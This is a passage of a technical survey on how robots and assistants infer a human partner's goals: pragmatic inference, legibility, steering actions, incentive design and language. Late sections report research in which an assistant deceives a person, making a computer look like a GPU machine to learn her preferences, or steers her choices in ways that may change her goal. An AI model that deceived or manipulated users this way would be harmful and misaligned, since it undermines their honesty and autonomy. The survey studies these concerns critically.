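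belief in the low shape = *b* · 1 / (*b* · 1 + (1 − *b*) · 1/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*)

This is the *inference ceiling*. It is below 1 whenever *b* is, and the follower cannot raise it by assuming a more rational human (a higher β), because the side block is not a mistake for either goal. In the earlier example with red and blue blocks, a higher β made the follower more confident because a step towards red was a mistake for someone who wanted blue.

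The last block completes the low shape if the robot puts it at the side and the tall shape if it puts it on top. The robot chooses the side only if its belief in the low shape is above 1/2. Its updated belief, 2*b*/(1 + *b*), equals 1/2 when *b* = 1/3, so a robot whose starting belief *b* is below 1/3 will choose the top.

At *b* = 0.2, the robot's belief in the low shape after a side block is 0.4/1.2, or 1/3. It still considers the tall shape twice as likely, so it completes that shape by putting its block on top. If the human starts with a top block instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, because nobody who wanted the low one would do that. It then completes the tall shape with a side block. A human who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call such a robot incorrigible in the short term, meaning that the human cannot correct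 its belief before it acts.

The same problem can arise whenever one move is best for two goals. If the true goal has *k* equally good moves and its rival has *m*, the belief in the true goal after a shared move can reach at most

*m* · *b* / (*m* · *b* + *k* · (1 − *b*))

The move is better evidence when the rival goal allows more alternatives. If four moves were equally good under the rival goal instead of two, the ceiling at *b* = 0.2 would be 1/2 instead of 1/3. When *k* and *m* are equal, as they are for the first block of the building, the robot learns nothing from the move.

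### How the pragmatic robot reaches certainty

The pedagogic human considers both blocks together. The table gives the joint reward for every combination.

| Human's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the low shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

She has to predict the literal robot's reply, and she assumes that it sometimes makes mistakes. This example again uses *b* = 0.2 and assumes that the robot she imagines follows the Boltzmann formula with its own β set to 1. After a side block, the robot gives the low shape a probability of 1/3, so it values a second side block at 0.67 and a top block at 1.33. It therefore adds a second side block 34% of the time. After a top block, it is certain of the tall shape and mistakenly adds another top block only 12% of the time.

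These percentages give the expected reward of each of her moves.

| Her goal | She places a side block | She places a top block |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A side block is better if she wants the low shape, and a top block is better if she wants the tall one, because it leaves the literal robot less likely to make a mistake. The two moves were equally good for the tall shape when she was acting alone. A perfectly rational pedagogic human who wants the tall shape would therefore never place a side block, so when the pragmatic robot sees a side block, its belief in the low shape rises to 1 from any nonzero value.

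This works only if the imagined robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best reply, it would build the tall shape after either move. The two moves would then be equally good for a human with either goal, so neither could serve as a signal. Any chance of a mistake breaks the tie, but if that chance is very small, the difference between the moves is tiny, and only an extremely careful human would act on it.

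The effect is large for people who are less than perfectly rational. If the pragmatic robot assumes that the human follows the table's values with β = 5, its belief in the low shape rises from 0.2 to 0.71 after a side block. If β is also 5 for the imagined robot, the imagined robot rarely makes mistakes, the values of the two moves differ by only about 0.07, and the pragmatic robot's belief reaches just 0.26. It would then still build the tall shape. Too much noise in the imagined robot is also a problem, because if it replies at random, both moves are equally good for the tall shape. In their simulations, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mostly set the imagined robot's β to 1.

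Under the reward table, a perfectly confident pragmatic robot places its block at the side whether the human has just placed a side block or a top block. This completes the low shape in the first case and the tall shape in the second. In this game, certainty about the goal matters because it stops the robot from overriding the human's choice.

### When one round of reasoning is enough

The chain could continue, with a human who anticipates the pragmatic robot, a robot that anticipates her, and so on. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that there is no need to go further if the game meets two conditions. First, the pedagogic human's best actions for one goal, called its signalling actions, must not be among her best actions for any other goal. Second, after any signalling action, the pair must still be able to do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

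In the proof, a perfectly rational pedagogic human takes a signalling action that lets the robot identify the goal, and from then on both can act with full information. Since signalling loses no reward, they earn exactly what the human would earn with a robot that already knew the goal, and no strategy can do better. The QMDP heuristic optimistically assumes that the robot will know the goal after one more step, which is true in these games.

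The building game meets both conditions, since either signal leads to the full two points. An algorithm can check the conditions for any game by going through each combination of goal, human action and robot action. This check takes about as long as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

Many games fail this test. In the game with paperclips and staples, the human sometimes gave up a little reward to make her preference clear, and θ had far more possible values than the three mixes she could make. In Minecraft, one action cannot identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. A signal that fits several goals only narrows the list of possible goals, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave that case to later work.

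Both players also have to give each action the same meaning. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. Using the blue button for the blue object is the obvious convention, but using it for the red object would work just as well if both players expected it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac resolve such ambiguities by starting the chain with the human acting alone, so an action that already suits a goal becomes the signal for it.

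"Zero cost" refers only to the game's payoff. It doesn't include the effort of predicting what the robot will infer, which may be considerable for someone who has never used the robot before.

### What if the human isn't signalling?

The pragmatic robot draws stronger conclusions than the literal one, so it can make worse mistakes if the human is simply doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019) prove in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that this pairing is the worst of the four in any game with a shared payoff. The table illustrates the ranking in the building game with *b* = 0.2, perfectly rational humans, and robots that always choose their best reply.

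| Human | Robot | Reward, low shape wanted | Reward, tall shape wanted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Acting alone | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Acting alone | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The general proof compares each row with the next. With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one because it plays the best reply to her. With a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the one acting alone because she adapts to that robot. With a human acting alone, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one because the literal robot plays the best reply to her.

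In the last row, a human who wants the tall shape places a side block half the time, since the choice makes no difference to her. The pragmatic robot takes that block as a request for the low shape. At *b* = 0.2, the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if over half of all people signal. At *b* = 0.01, the share must exceed 98%, because nearly everyone wants the tall shape and the literal robot's guess is almost always right.

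Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on data that Ho and colleagues collected from 60 people. Each person walked across a grid to a goal worth ten points. The grid had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others acted as teachers. They knew that a learner would see their route and then cross a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The teachers often visited several safe colours or walked in loops over safe tiles.

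Each robot then had to guess the rules from the routes. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. In simulations where the teachers followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pragmatic robot was more accurate.

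This is partly because people vary. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still ahead at 90%, so real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways that harm the pragmatic robot more.

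Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better and still be worse for inferring their goals. In their constructed example, the less accurate model leads to the better inference because its error happens to cancel an error in the robot's initial belief.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more to what people do, regardless of how accurate the model is. This gives people more control over the outcome and makes the robot less prone to overconfidence. In the building game, a person working with the pragmatic robot can always get the shape she wants. If her first attempt goes wrong, she can learn to start the tall shape with a top block. Learning can't help her get the low shape from the literal robot, because neither move produces it.

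The reply is also strong when the robot's initial belief is wrong. If the robot believes that 20% of people want the low shape but half of them do, then with humans acting alone, the literal robot earns an average of 1.0 and the pragmatic one 1.5. The literal robot is therefore safer when its initial belief is accurate and people aren't signalling, while the pragmatic robot is safer when people need to correct a mistaken belief. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have only simulated their building game, so nobody yet knows how quickly real users would discover its signals.

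### The price of being unpredictable

Being readable can also conflict with the leader's own interests. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated Stackelberg games in which the leader commits to a strategy that may be random, such as stopping at 60% of crossings. The follower has to estimate this percentage from the leader's past actions. The hidden information is therefore a strategy rather than a goal, and the players have different payoffs.

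Their example is a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian at the roadside. The car gains 2 if it drives on while the pedestrian waits, but loses 8 if the pedestrian steps out and forces it to brake hard. If it stops, it gets 0. The pedestrian gets 1 for crossing without waiting, 2 for waiting for a car that stops and 0 for waiting for one that doesn't. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the car stops more than half the time.

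If the pedestrian knew the car's strategy, the car would do best to stop just over half the time, averaging a payoff of about 1. But a pedestrian who has seen the car only once expects it to repeat what it did. Half the time the car drove on, so the pedestrian crosses and the car averages −4. The other half of the time the pedestrian waits and the car gets 1. The car's overall average is therefore −1.5, which is 2.5 lower than if the pedestrian knew its strategy. Karabag and colleagues call this difference the *inferability gap*.

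The same arithmetic gives the car's average return for other strategies. The pedestrian waits if the car has stopped in most encounters so far.

| Chance that the car stops | Pedestrian knows the strategy | After 1 encounter | After 9 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

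If the pedestrian knows the car's strategy, the best of these strategies is to stop just over half the time. If the pedestrian is still learning it, the best is to stop 90% of the time after one encounter and 75% after nine. Being easier to predict lowers the car's payoff with an informed pedestrian, but it also reduces the harm to that payoff when a pedestrian is mistaken about the strategy.

Karabag and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap when the follower chooses by the Boltzmann formula. The limit is proportional to the randomness of the leader's strategy and to how sharply the follower responds to its estimate. It shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds the follower has seen, so four times as many rounds halve it. A leader who always does the same thing has no gap after the first round. If the follower is perfectly rational, the leader's strategy is especially risky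 when it is close to a point where the follower switches its response, because a small error in the estimate can change what the follower does.

In a driving simulator, 24 people then played a similar game with the same payoffs. They had to turn left at a junction while a self-driving car approached. Each person met two types of car, 15 times each, and each type stopped with a fixed probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The car that stopped 60% of the time would have done better than the more cautious ones if people had known its strategy. In practice, it did worse than the cars that stopped 75% and 90% of the time. Its average return was negative, so it would have done better to stop every time.

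Only about eight people encountered each type of car, and their behavior differed somewhat from the model's assumptions. Their first estimates were mostly close to 50%, and they stopped more often than their observations justified. But their estimates approached the true probability fastest for the most predictable cars, which supports the mechanism behind the result.

These findings transfer only partly to games with a shared payoff. The car gains from randomness because its payoff is higher when the pedestrian waits, even if the car is not going to stop. Karabag and colleagues show that when the players' interests nearly coincide, the leader can choose a predictable strategy while losing very little payoff. A leader with a hidden goal normally has no reason to randomise, but it may still have to give up some payoff to distinguish its goal from others.

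### Legible leaders in teams

In research on robot movement, an action is *legible* if an observer can quickly tell which goal it serves. The most legible route is often longer than the direct one. For example, an agent that wants one apple can show which one by keeping well away from the others, even if the direct route passes close to them.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, tested whether such detours help a team finish sooner. The leader knew the order in which the team had to collect a set of targets, and the follower used Bayes' rule to infer the next target from the leader's moves. One version of the leader took the best actions for the task. The other version's reward for each move was the probability that an observer would assign to the true target after seeing that move. Both agents were programs, and both versions of the team faced the same starting layouts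 and target orders.

In the first task, two agents had to collect six pieces of food, and both had to be present to pick up each one. Faria and colleagues ran 250 simulations for each leader on each of seven grids, from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20. Teams with the legible leader needed significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids. On the other two, the teams took nearly the same number of steps, 38 and 39 on the smallest grid and 54 and 55 on the 8 × 8 grid.

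The follower also recognised each target sooner with the legible leader, by between half a step and a full step per target on grids up to 8 × 8 and by about 8 to 17 steps on the larger ones. A larger grid offers more routes, so the leader can find one that distinguishes the true target from the others early.

The second task was to surround seven prey that fled from the two hunters, with 200 simulations for each leader and grid.

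| Grid | Steps to catch all prey, legible leader | Steps to catch all prey, optimal leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | about 90 | about 113 |
| 15 × 15 | about 135 | about 135 |
| 20 × 20 | about 315 | about 315 |

On the middle grid, the follower identified the next prey sooner with the legible leader, but the team did not catch prey any faster. Faria and colleagues suggest that a direct chase gives the prey less time to gather in groups, which offsets the advantage of a clear signal. Unlike food, prey moves while the leader makes a detour. Faria and colleagues also warn that in contests between teams, a legible leader may give its opponents time to organise.

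The legible leader in these experiments kept acting legibly after the follower had identified the target. Faria and colleagues propose that future leaders switch between legible and optimal behaviour as the situation requires.

### Stopping the signal once it has worked

In *Interactive Inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022), a simulated leader makes that switch without a separate rule for it. Two agents start at opposite ends of a small maze and have to press the same button, red or blue, but only the leader knows which. The leader can reach it in three moves through a central corridor or five around the edge. The corridor leads to both buttons, so the short route reveals the leader's choice only on the last move. The long route reveals it almost immediately, because nobody who wanted the other button would go that way.

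The leader scores each route by how likely it is to bring about the preferred outcome and how much uncertainty it is likely to remove. The uncertainty is about the joint goal, which includes what the follower will do. As the follower learns which button is right, less uncertainty remains, and the short route becomes more attractive.

Across 100 simulated pairs, leaders strongly favoured the long route in the first five trials and were more likely to take the short route from about the tenth. When Maisto and colleagues removed the uncertainty term from the score, leaders took the long route less often, and pairs took longer to agree on a button and succeed regularly. The switch from the long route to the short one resembles the behaviour of people in an earlier experiment with the same maze, who usually took the short route only when they thought their partner was nearly certain.

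This leader values removing uncertainty separately from completing the task, whereas Fisac and colleagues' pedagogic human values it only for the better help that follows. Both approaches lead to the same behavior in the maze, where the follower needs to know the button in order to succeed. Their behavior could differ in a task where the follower would do the same thing whatever the goal, because this leader might still make a detour to reveal the goal.

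### When the detour is worth it

A leader that cares only about the shared payoff should compare the cost of a signal with the mistakes it prevents. Suppose the signal costs *c*, and it lowers the probability that the follower makes a mistake from *e*₀ to *e*₁. If a mistake costs *L*, the signal is worth sending when

*c* < (*e*₀ − *e*₁) · *L*

In the maze, the long route takes two extra moves. If the follower would otherwise guess between the buttons, a clear signal lowers the chance of failure from 1/2 to zero, so it is worth sending when a failed trial is worse than four extra moves. If the follower is already 90% likely to choose correctly, the signal is worth sending only when a failure is worse than 20 extra moves. The leader should therefore signal early, while the follower is still unsure and much of the shared work remains. If the goal stays the same over many rounds, one signal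 can prevent mistakes in all of them, so a longer detour is justified.

A signal is of no use if the leader's ordinary actions already make the goal clear. In ColorGrid, an efficient leader reveals the valuable colour about every five steps just by collecting blocks, so a detour to signal it would add little. Signalling also doesn't help if the follower cannot interpret the signal. With the literal robot at *b* = 0.2, a human who wants the low shape cannot get a better result with any signal. And where the leader can state the goal aloud, a detour makes sense only if it takes less time or effort than speaking.

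To apply this rule, the leader has to estimate *e*₀, which depends on what the follower currently believes. This is easier in the maze simulations because the two agents exchange their positions and actions at every step. A person working with a robot may not realize that the robot is about to build the wrong shape until it places the block.

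## Robots that act to make the leader reveal the goal

To know when a signal is worth sending, a leader has to guess what the robot believes. The robot has access to its own beliefs, so it can act to make her next move informative. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues had a self-driving car nudge into a human driver's lane to test her driving style. Two drivers may behave alike on an open road but react quite differently when a car starts to move in front of them. In simulations and a user study, the car estimated people's internal states significantly better by probing than by only watching.

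The nudge does nothing for the driver. A robot that is supposed to be helping her needs probes that also move the task forward.

### Critical decision points

*Planning with Critical Decision Points* (Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues, 2024) introduced critical decision points, the states in which different goals require different next actions. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues) extended the idea to long shared tasks.

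Their robot starts with a list of possible goals and a *policy bank* for each one, which is a set of sensible ways to pursue it. A cook can add the ingredients of an omelette in several orders, for example. The robot averages the policies in each bank to get one probability distribution over the person's next action for each goal. It then adds up the differences between these distributions over all pairs of goals:

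*M*(*s*) = Σ *D*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)

*D* can be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. Suppose someone making a salad would put the kale in the bowl 90% of the time and in the pan 10% of the time, while someone making a stew would do the reverse. The distance is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Earlier in the task, when both recipes call for fetching the kale, the distance is 0. A state counts as critical when *M* exceeds a chosen threshold. Because the robot averages within each bank, differences between two ways of making the same salad don't make a state critical.

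*M* gives every pair of goals equal weight, whatever the robot currently believes, so a state could score highly for separating two recipes that the robot has already ruled out. Expected information gain, the usual alternative, takes the robot's belief into account, but Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues argue that it can make a robot spend too long exploring whatever it is unsure about. In their cooking task, they address the weakness in *M* by making the predicted actions depend on all previous actions.

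### When a detour pays for itself

Suppose a person is walking down a corridor to either the workshop or the store, and the robot considers them equally likely. The corridor forks at her tenth step. Her first nine steps are the same for either goal, so the robot's belief stays at 50–50 until the fork. The robot could instead block the corridor with its trolley, which would send her through a side hall. The routes to the workshop and the store split at her first step in the hall, but each is three steps longer than the corridor route.

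With two equally likely goals, the robot's uncertainty has an entropy of 1 bit. If the person takes the correct branch with probability *p*, the robot's belief in the room she turns towards becomes *p*, and the information gained is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

To compare bits with steps, suppose the robot is preparing one of the rooms for her. Each step of work earns a point in the right room and loses one in the wrong room, and each extra step she walks loses a point. At 50–50, the robot's work earns nothing on average. After the fork it earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points per step, so it makes up for the points lost on the detour after 3/(2*p* − 1) steps of work.

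| Chance that she takes the correct branch | Information gained (bits) | Points per step of work afterwards | Steps of work that repay the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Without the detour, the robot would learn the same thing in the corridor nine steps later, so the detour can help only during those nine steps. It is worthwhile if *p* is above 2/3. A robot that overestimates how carefully she walks will therefore send her on detours that aren't worth taking.

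The number of bits is a poor measure of how useful the information is. When *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the information more than doubles, but the points per step rise by only half. A planner that adds information to task progress must therefore choose how much weight to give each, and the right weighting depends on what the robot can do once it knows the goal.

### Using up the ambiguous moves

The kitchen robot of Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues can draw out a person's goal without blocking their way. It looks four actions ahead, alternating its own possible actions with the replies it expects from the person. It scores each possible future on how well it advances the task and how much information it would give about the goal. The robot takes the first action of the best future, watches what the person does, updates its belief and plans again. The researchers chose the weights by trial,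 with 1 for the task score and 10 for the information score. The two scores have different scales, so information doesn't necessarily count ten times as much.

The task score favours actions that suit many recipes, such as collecting water or fetching a spoon. Like the butter in the earlier QMDP example, these are useful even if the robot has guessed the wrong dish. Once the robot has done these general steps, the steps left for the person are mostly specific to one dish. If salad and stew are the likely dishes, the robot finishes gathering the ingredients they share and leaves the next step to the person. She then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which reveals the dish.

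The researchers tested this in simulation with 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. The simulated cook and the robot took turns, and a recipe took 18.7 steps on average. There were too many possible orders of steps to list, so a neural network estimated the probability of each recipe from the actions so far. The network was trained on 10,000 valid sequences for each recipe and correctly identified the recipe for 84% of the sequences held back for testing. To keep the search manageable, the robot considered only the five most likely actions at each level, which gives at most 5⁴ = 625 futures.

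They compared the robot with three others. The first maximised information gain, using a method adapted from Sadigh and colleagues. The second used the 2024 version of critical decision points, which ignores earlier actions. The third, Bayesian Delegation, worked towards the most likely recipe without trying to influence the cook.

| Robot's method | Extra steps per meal | Robot's turns wasted (approximate) |
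|---|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 | 7% |
| Information gain | 7.02 | 55% |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 74% |

The last column follows from the turn-taking. The simulated cook makes no mistakes, so the robot must take the extra steps, and it takes about half of the turns.

With the new method, the robot usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the meal and its last wrong guess at about the midpoint, both earlier than with the other methods. The timing of the first correct guess is less informative, because a robot that guesses many times will sometimes be right by luck.

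The gap in extra steps is large, but the rules of the game probably widen it. Neither player can pass a turn, so an unsure robot has to act, and a robot that could wait might waste far fewer actions. Bayesian Delegation also looked only two actions ahead instead of four.

The researchers tested the score by removing one part at a time. A robot scored only on taking general actions predicted the recipe well but avoided the specific work that would have finished the meal. A robot scored only on changing its belief predicted poorly, although it took fewer unnecessary steps. Much of the improvement in goal recognition therefore seems to come from leaving the revealing moves to the person, and less from the part of the score meant to seek information.

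A robot arm then made two of the recipes with artificial ingredients and one of the researchers as its partner. The new method took one extra step on a kale and tomato smoothie, while the others took seven to ten. On a nut and chocolate parfait it took three, compared with eight to ten. The robot identified the researcher's actions by listening to her describe them, but she didn't talk about her goal. The researchers recruited no participants and didn't measure comfort, so the trials show that the method runs on a real robot, but not whether people would notice the steering or mind it.

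### Steering someone who doesn't want to be read

The same paper tests critical decision points in a game of hide-and-seek, where the two players have opposing interests. The hider loses if the seeker works out her route, so she won't help the seeker as a cooperative partner would. This makes the game a harder test of the steering.

The seeker knows six to eight routes that the hider might be following, but not which one. It identifies the squares of the map where the routes diverge. The hider moves away when she sees the seeker, so the seeker shows itself on the side that will drive her towards one of these squares, then moves out of view. She returns to her route, and her next move reveals which route it is.

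In four simulated environments, with 20 trials in each, this seeker caught the hider faster than one that explored at random and one that only tried to get close. The chasing seeker kept coming into view and triggering new evasive moves, which revealed nothing about the hider's route. In a laboratory test, a researcher drove the hider robot along each of six routes five times. The steering seeker needed 27 steps on average. The random seeker needed 39 more than that, and the chasing seeker 24 more than the steering seeker. Catch times measure goal recognition only indirectly, because a seeker can also catch the hider by chance.

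Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues note that steering helps only where critical decision points are rare. If the person reaches one every few steps anyway, the robot can just watch, as a follower can in ColorGrid when the leader collects blocks efficiently.

A robot may also be able to learn more by moving itself, without trying to influence the person. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition*, study an observer with a limited field of view. Suppose the person has two possible goals and the observer can monitor only one square. A square on the way to only one goal is a much better choice than a square on the way to both, even though the person is almost certain to cross the shared square, because not seeing her on the way to one goal is evidence for the other.

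Their observer keeps a joint belief about where the person is and where she is going, so it also learns from not seeing her. One version moved towards her most likely position. It identified the goal by the end of the walk in 82% of trials on a small grid where the two started close together, and in 60% on a large grid where they started far apart. An observer that looked for the person and followed her, but learned only from actual sightings, identified the goal in 66% of trials on the small grid and 16% on the large one. The observer's movement doesn't burden the person, but it can't make her reach a fork sooner. In the corridor, even an observer with a perfect view would learn nothing about her goal for nine steps.

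### Learning from a partner's response

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) analyses an assistant with much more power over its partner's surroundings. At the start of each episode, the assistant commits to a policy, such as which doors it will unlock in a maze. The partner, who knows the shared reward, learns this policy and plans her best response. The assistant then infers the reward from the response it observes. Because it commits first, the assistant is the leader in the Stackelberg sense, although it is the follower in a hidden-goal game.

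How fast the assistant learns depends on how much its policy changes what happens next. Suppose the partner can collect one of two rewards, worth *a* in room A and *b* in room B, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. Room A is three steps nearer. If she goes there, the assistant learns only that *a* is more than 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 times *b*. If she is perfectly rational and the assistant can't change her route by unlocking different doors, she does the same thing in every episode, and the assistant learns nothing more after the first.

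If the assistant can lengthen the route to room A, it can find out how much farther away A must be before she chooses B. Suppose she still chooses A when it is three steps farther away than B, but chooses B when A is four steps farther. The first choice means that 0.73*a* is more than *b*, and the second that 0.66*a* is less than *b*, so the reward in A must be between 1.37 and 1.52 times the reward in B.

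Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the partner responds perfectly and the assistant can create any transition probabilities it likes, the assistant always has a policy for which a single response identifies the reward function. The identification is up to a change of scale and an added constant, neither of which affects the best plan. But finding this policy generally requires already knowing the reward function. Without that knowledge, the assistant can test a guess by setting up the environment that would identify the reward if the guess were right.

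Their practical algorithm is simpler. Each of the partner's responses rules out every reward function under which it would not have been a best response. The assistant picks one of the remaining functions at random, commits to the best policy for it and observes the partner's response. The algorithm's average regret per episode tends to zero, provided that any reward function leading to a poor joint plan also predicts the wrong response. Without that condition, the assistant could keep locking a door that the partner needs without ever seeing a response that contradicts its guess. While the assistant learns, the partner has to work in environments built around its wrong guesses.

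In one of their simulations, the two agents steer a cart through a 7 × 7 maze to collect three rewards. At each step, the assistant unlocks two of the four doors and the partner chooses the direction. After a few episodes, an assistant that kept updating its policy had much lower regret than one that learned only from the response to its first policy. When the partner made mistakes, seeing her repeat the same maze helped, but seeing her in new mazes helped much more. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to choosing where an expert should give demonstrations. In its example, the chosen mazes reveal all the expert's goal squares and most of the lava she avoids.

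Few assistants have this much control. The cooking robot can't change the recipes and can only use up the steps the recipes have in common. The theory also requires the human partner to know the robot's policy in advance, which a person normally wouldn't.

### Paying people to behave differently

An observer that can't rearrange the environment may still be able to change the rewards in it. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), an observer offers agents bonuses for certain actions. It chooses the bonuses so that different types of agent will respond differently. In the paper's terms, the observer is the "leader" and the agents with the hidden type are the "followers", which is the reverse of the usage here. The two sides also don't share a payoff.

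In their main simulation, an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with red and yellow flags, and the observer sees it only through imperfect sensors. There are five equally likely types. They differ in how much they value each colour of flag, how much they lose by taking longer and how often they slip sideways. The observer can attach bonuses to the actions in 20 of the squares. It offers the same bonuses to every type and chooses them to minimise

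remaining entropy + 0.1 × total bonuses on offer

| | Without bonuses | With bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining entropy (bits) | 2.05 | 0.87 |
| Average true-positive rate | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Total bonuses on offer | 0 | 5.26 |

Five equally likely types have an entropy of 2.32 bits, so the observer learned about 0.28 bits from ordinary behaviour and 1.46 bits with the bonuses. The true-positive rate is the share of agents of a given type that the observer classified correctly, and guessing would give 20%. The observer drew each answer at random from its belief, so it could have done at least as well by always naming the most likely type.

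The cost counts each offered bonus once, whether or not anyone collects it, so it isn't what the observer would actually pay. The experiment also assumes that the observer knows exactly how each type will respond. With real people, an unexpected response to a bonus could lead the observer to infer the wrong type.

Bonuses are a problematic way for an assistant to learn its partner's goal because they can change what the partner does. If a robot rewarded a cook for using kale, it would learn something from her choice about how much she wanted a salad, but she might make a dish she wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

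### Burden and manipulation

The same worry applies to steering. In the corridor, the robot decides that what it can learn is worth making the person walk three extra steps, and she may not know why the trolley is there. Even the gentler method in the kitchen works by narrowing her choices.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues don't discuss manipulation directly, but they give two answers to the concern about burden. First, their robot never acts only to learn the goal. Each action must also make sense for the task, and when there is little left to learn, the robot chooses actions mainly for the task. Second, they point out that questions are a burden too. Someone who asks for oatmeal may then have to explain whether she wants milk or water, which toppings to prepare and in what order to do everything.

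The 0.70 extra steps per meal support the first answer, at least for simulated cooks. Neither answer addresses the possibility that steering changes the person's goal. The researchers assume that she has a fixed goal and never makes a mistake, so her choice at a decision point can only reveal what she already wanted. A real cook might decide to make a parfait because she finds yogurt and a glass in front of her. The robot would then infer that she had wanted a parfait all along, even though its own actions had partly caused her to want one.

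A shared payoff doesn't guarantee honesty either. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors, and only a little about the brand. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she likes. The assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine. If she picks the one she prefers, the assistant learns which type of processor she wants for later jobs, and she loses only her favourite brand this time. As in the corridor example, the gains on later jobs outweigh this loss if there are enough of them.

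Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind, the best possible result requires either such interference or a person who ignores her immediate preference and uses her choice as a code. She might pick the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs", but only if she and the assistant had agreed on this beforehand. They also prove that neither is needed if the person and the assistant can send each other messages. The proof assumes that messages take no effort to send and are always understood. In practice, as the researchers say, asking her before every decision would be cumbersome, so the assistant might prefer to learn her preference by interfering.

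## Telling and asking: what explicit communication adds

A leader can also state her goal, or answer a question about it, instead of leaving the follower to infer it from her actions. The follower may learn more from one sentence than from twenty moves. But talking interrupts the task, and people often leave out part of what they want. The follower therefore has to infer the goal from both what the leader says and what she does, and decide when a question is worth the interruption.

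### Words as evidence

Bayes' rule can treat a sentence in the same way as an action. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, model a person who gives a robot an instruction *u* and then works alongside it. After the instruction and *t* actions, the belief in goal *g* is

belief in *g* ∝ P(*g*) × P(*u* | *g*) × P(*a*₁ | *g*) × … × P(*a*ₜ | *g*)

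The new factor, P(*u* | *g*), is the probability that someone with goal *g* would say *u*. To estimate it, the program plans how the pair would reach the goal and picks out the steps that need the robot's help, such as unlocking a door. A language model then calculates how likely *u* is as a request for those steps.

In one of their scenes, the person wants one of four gems. She can reach the green one without help, the red one is closest to a red door, and the yellow and blue ones are closest to a blue door. She asks the robot to unlock the blue door. Suppose this request is four times as likely from someone who wants the yellow or blue gem as from someone who wants the red or green one. The belief in each gem starts at 25%, and the request changes it to 40% each for yellow and blue and 10% each for red and green. She then takes a step that has a probability of 0.8 if she wants the blue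 gem and 0.2 if she doesn't, which raises the belief in blue to 73%. Without the request, the same step would have raised it to 57%.

Ying and colleagues asked 120 people to judge such scenes, half of them with the instructions and half without. The correlation between the model's beliefs and people's judgements was 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without, and both people and the model identified the right goal sooner with instructions. Because the participants were onlookers and the researchers wrote the instructions, the study is better evidence of how people interpret requests than of what people would say to a robot.

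### A kitchen robot that asks questions

The gem scenes have four possible goals, but a robot helping in a kitchen doesn't know in advance which dishes a person might make. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this problem, called BALI, in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The person takes a first action and states a loose preference, such as wanting something sweet and healthy, and then takes turns with the robot.

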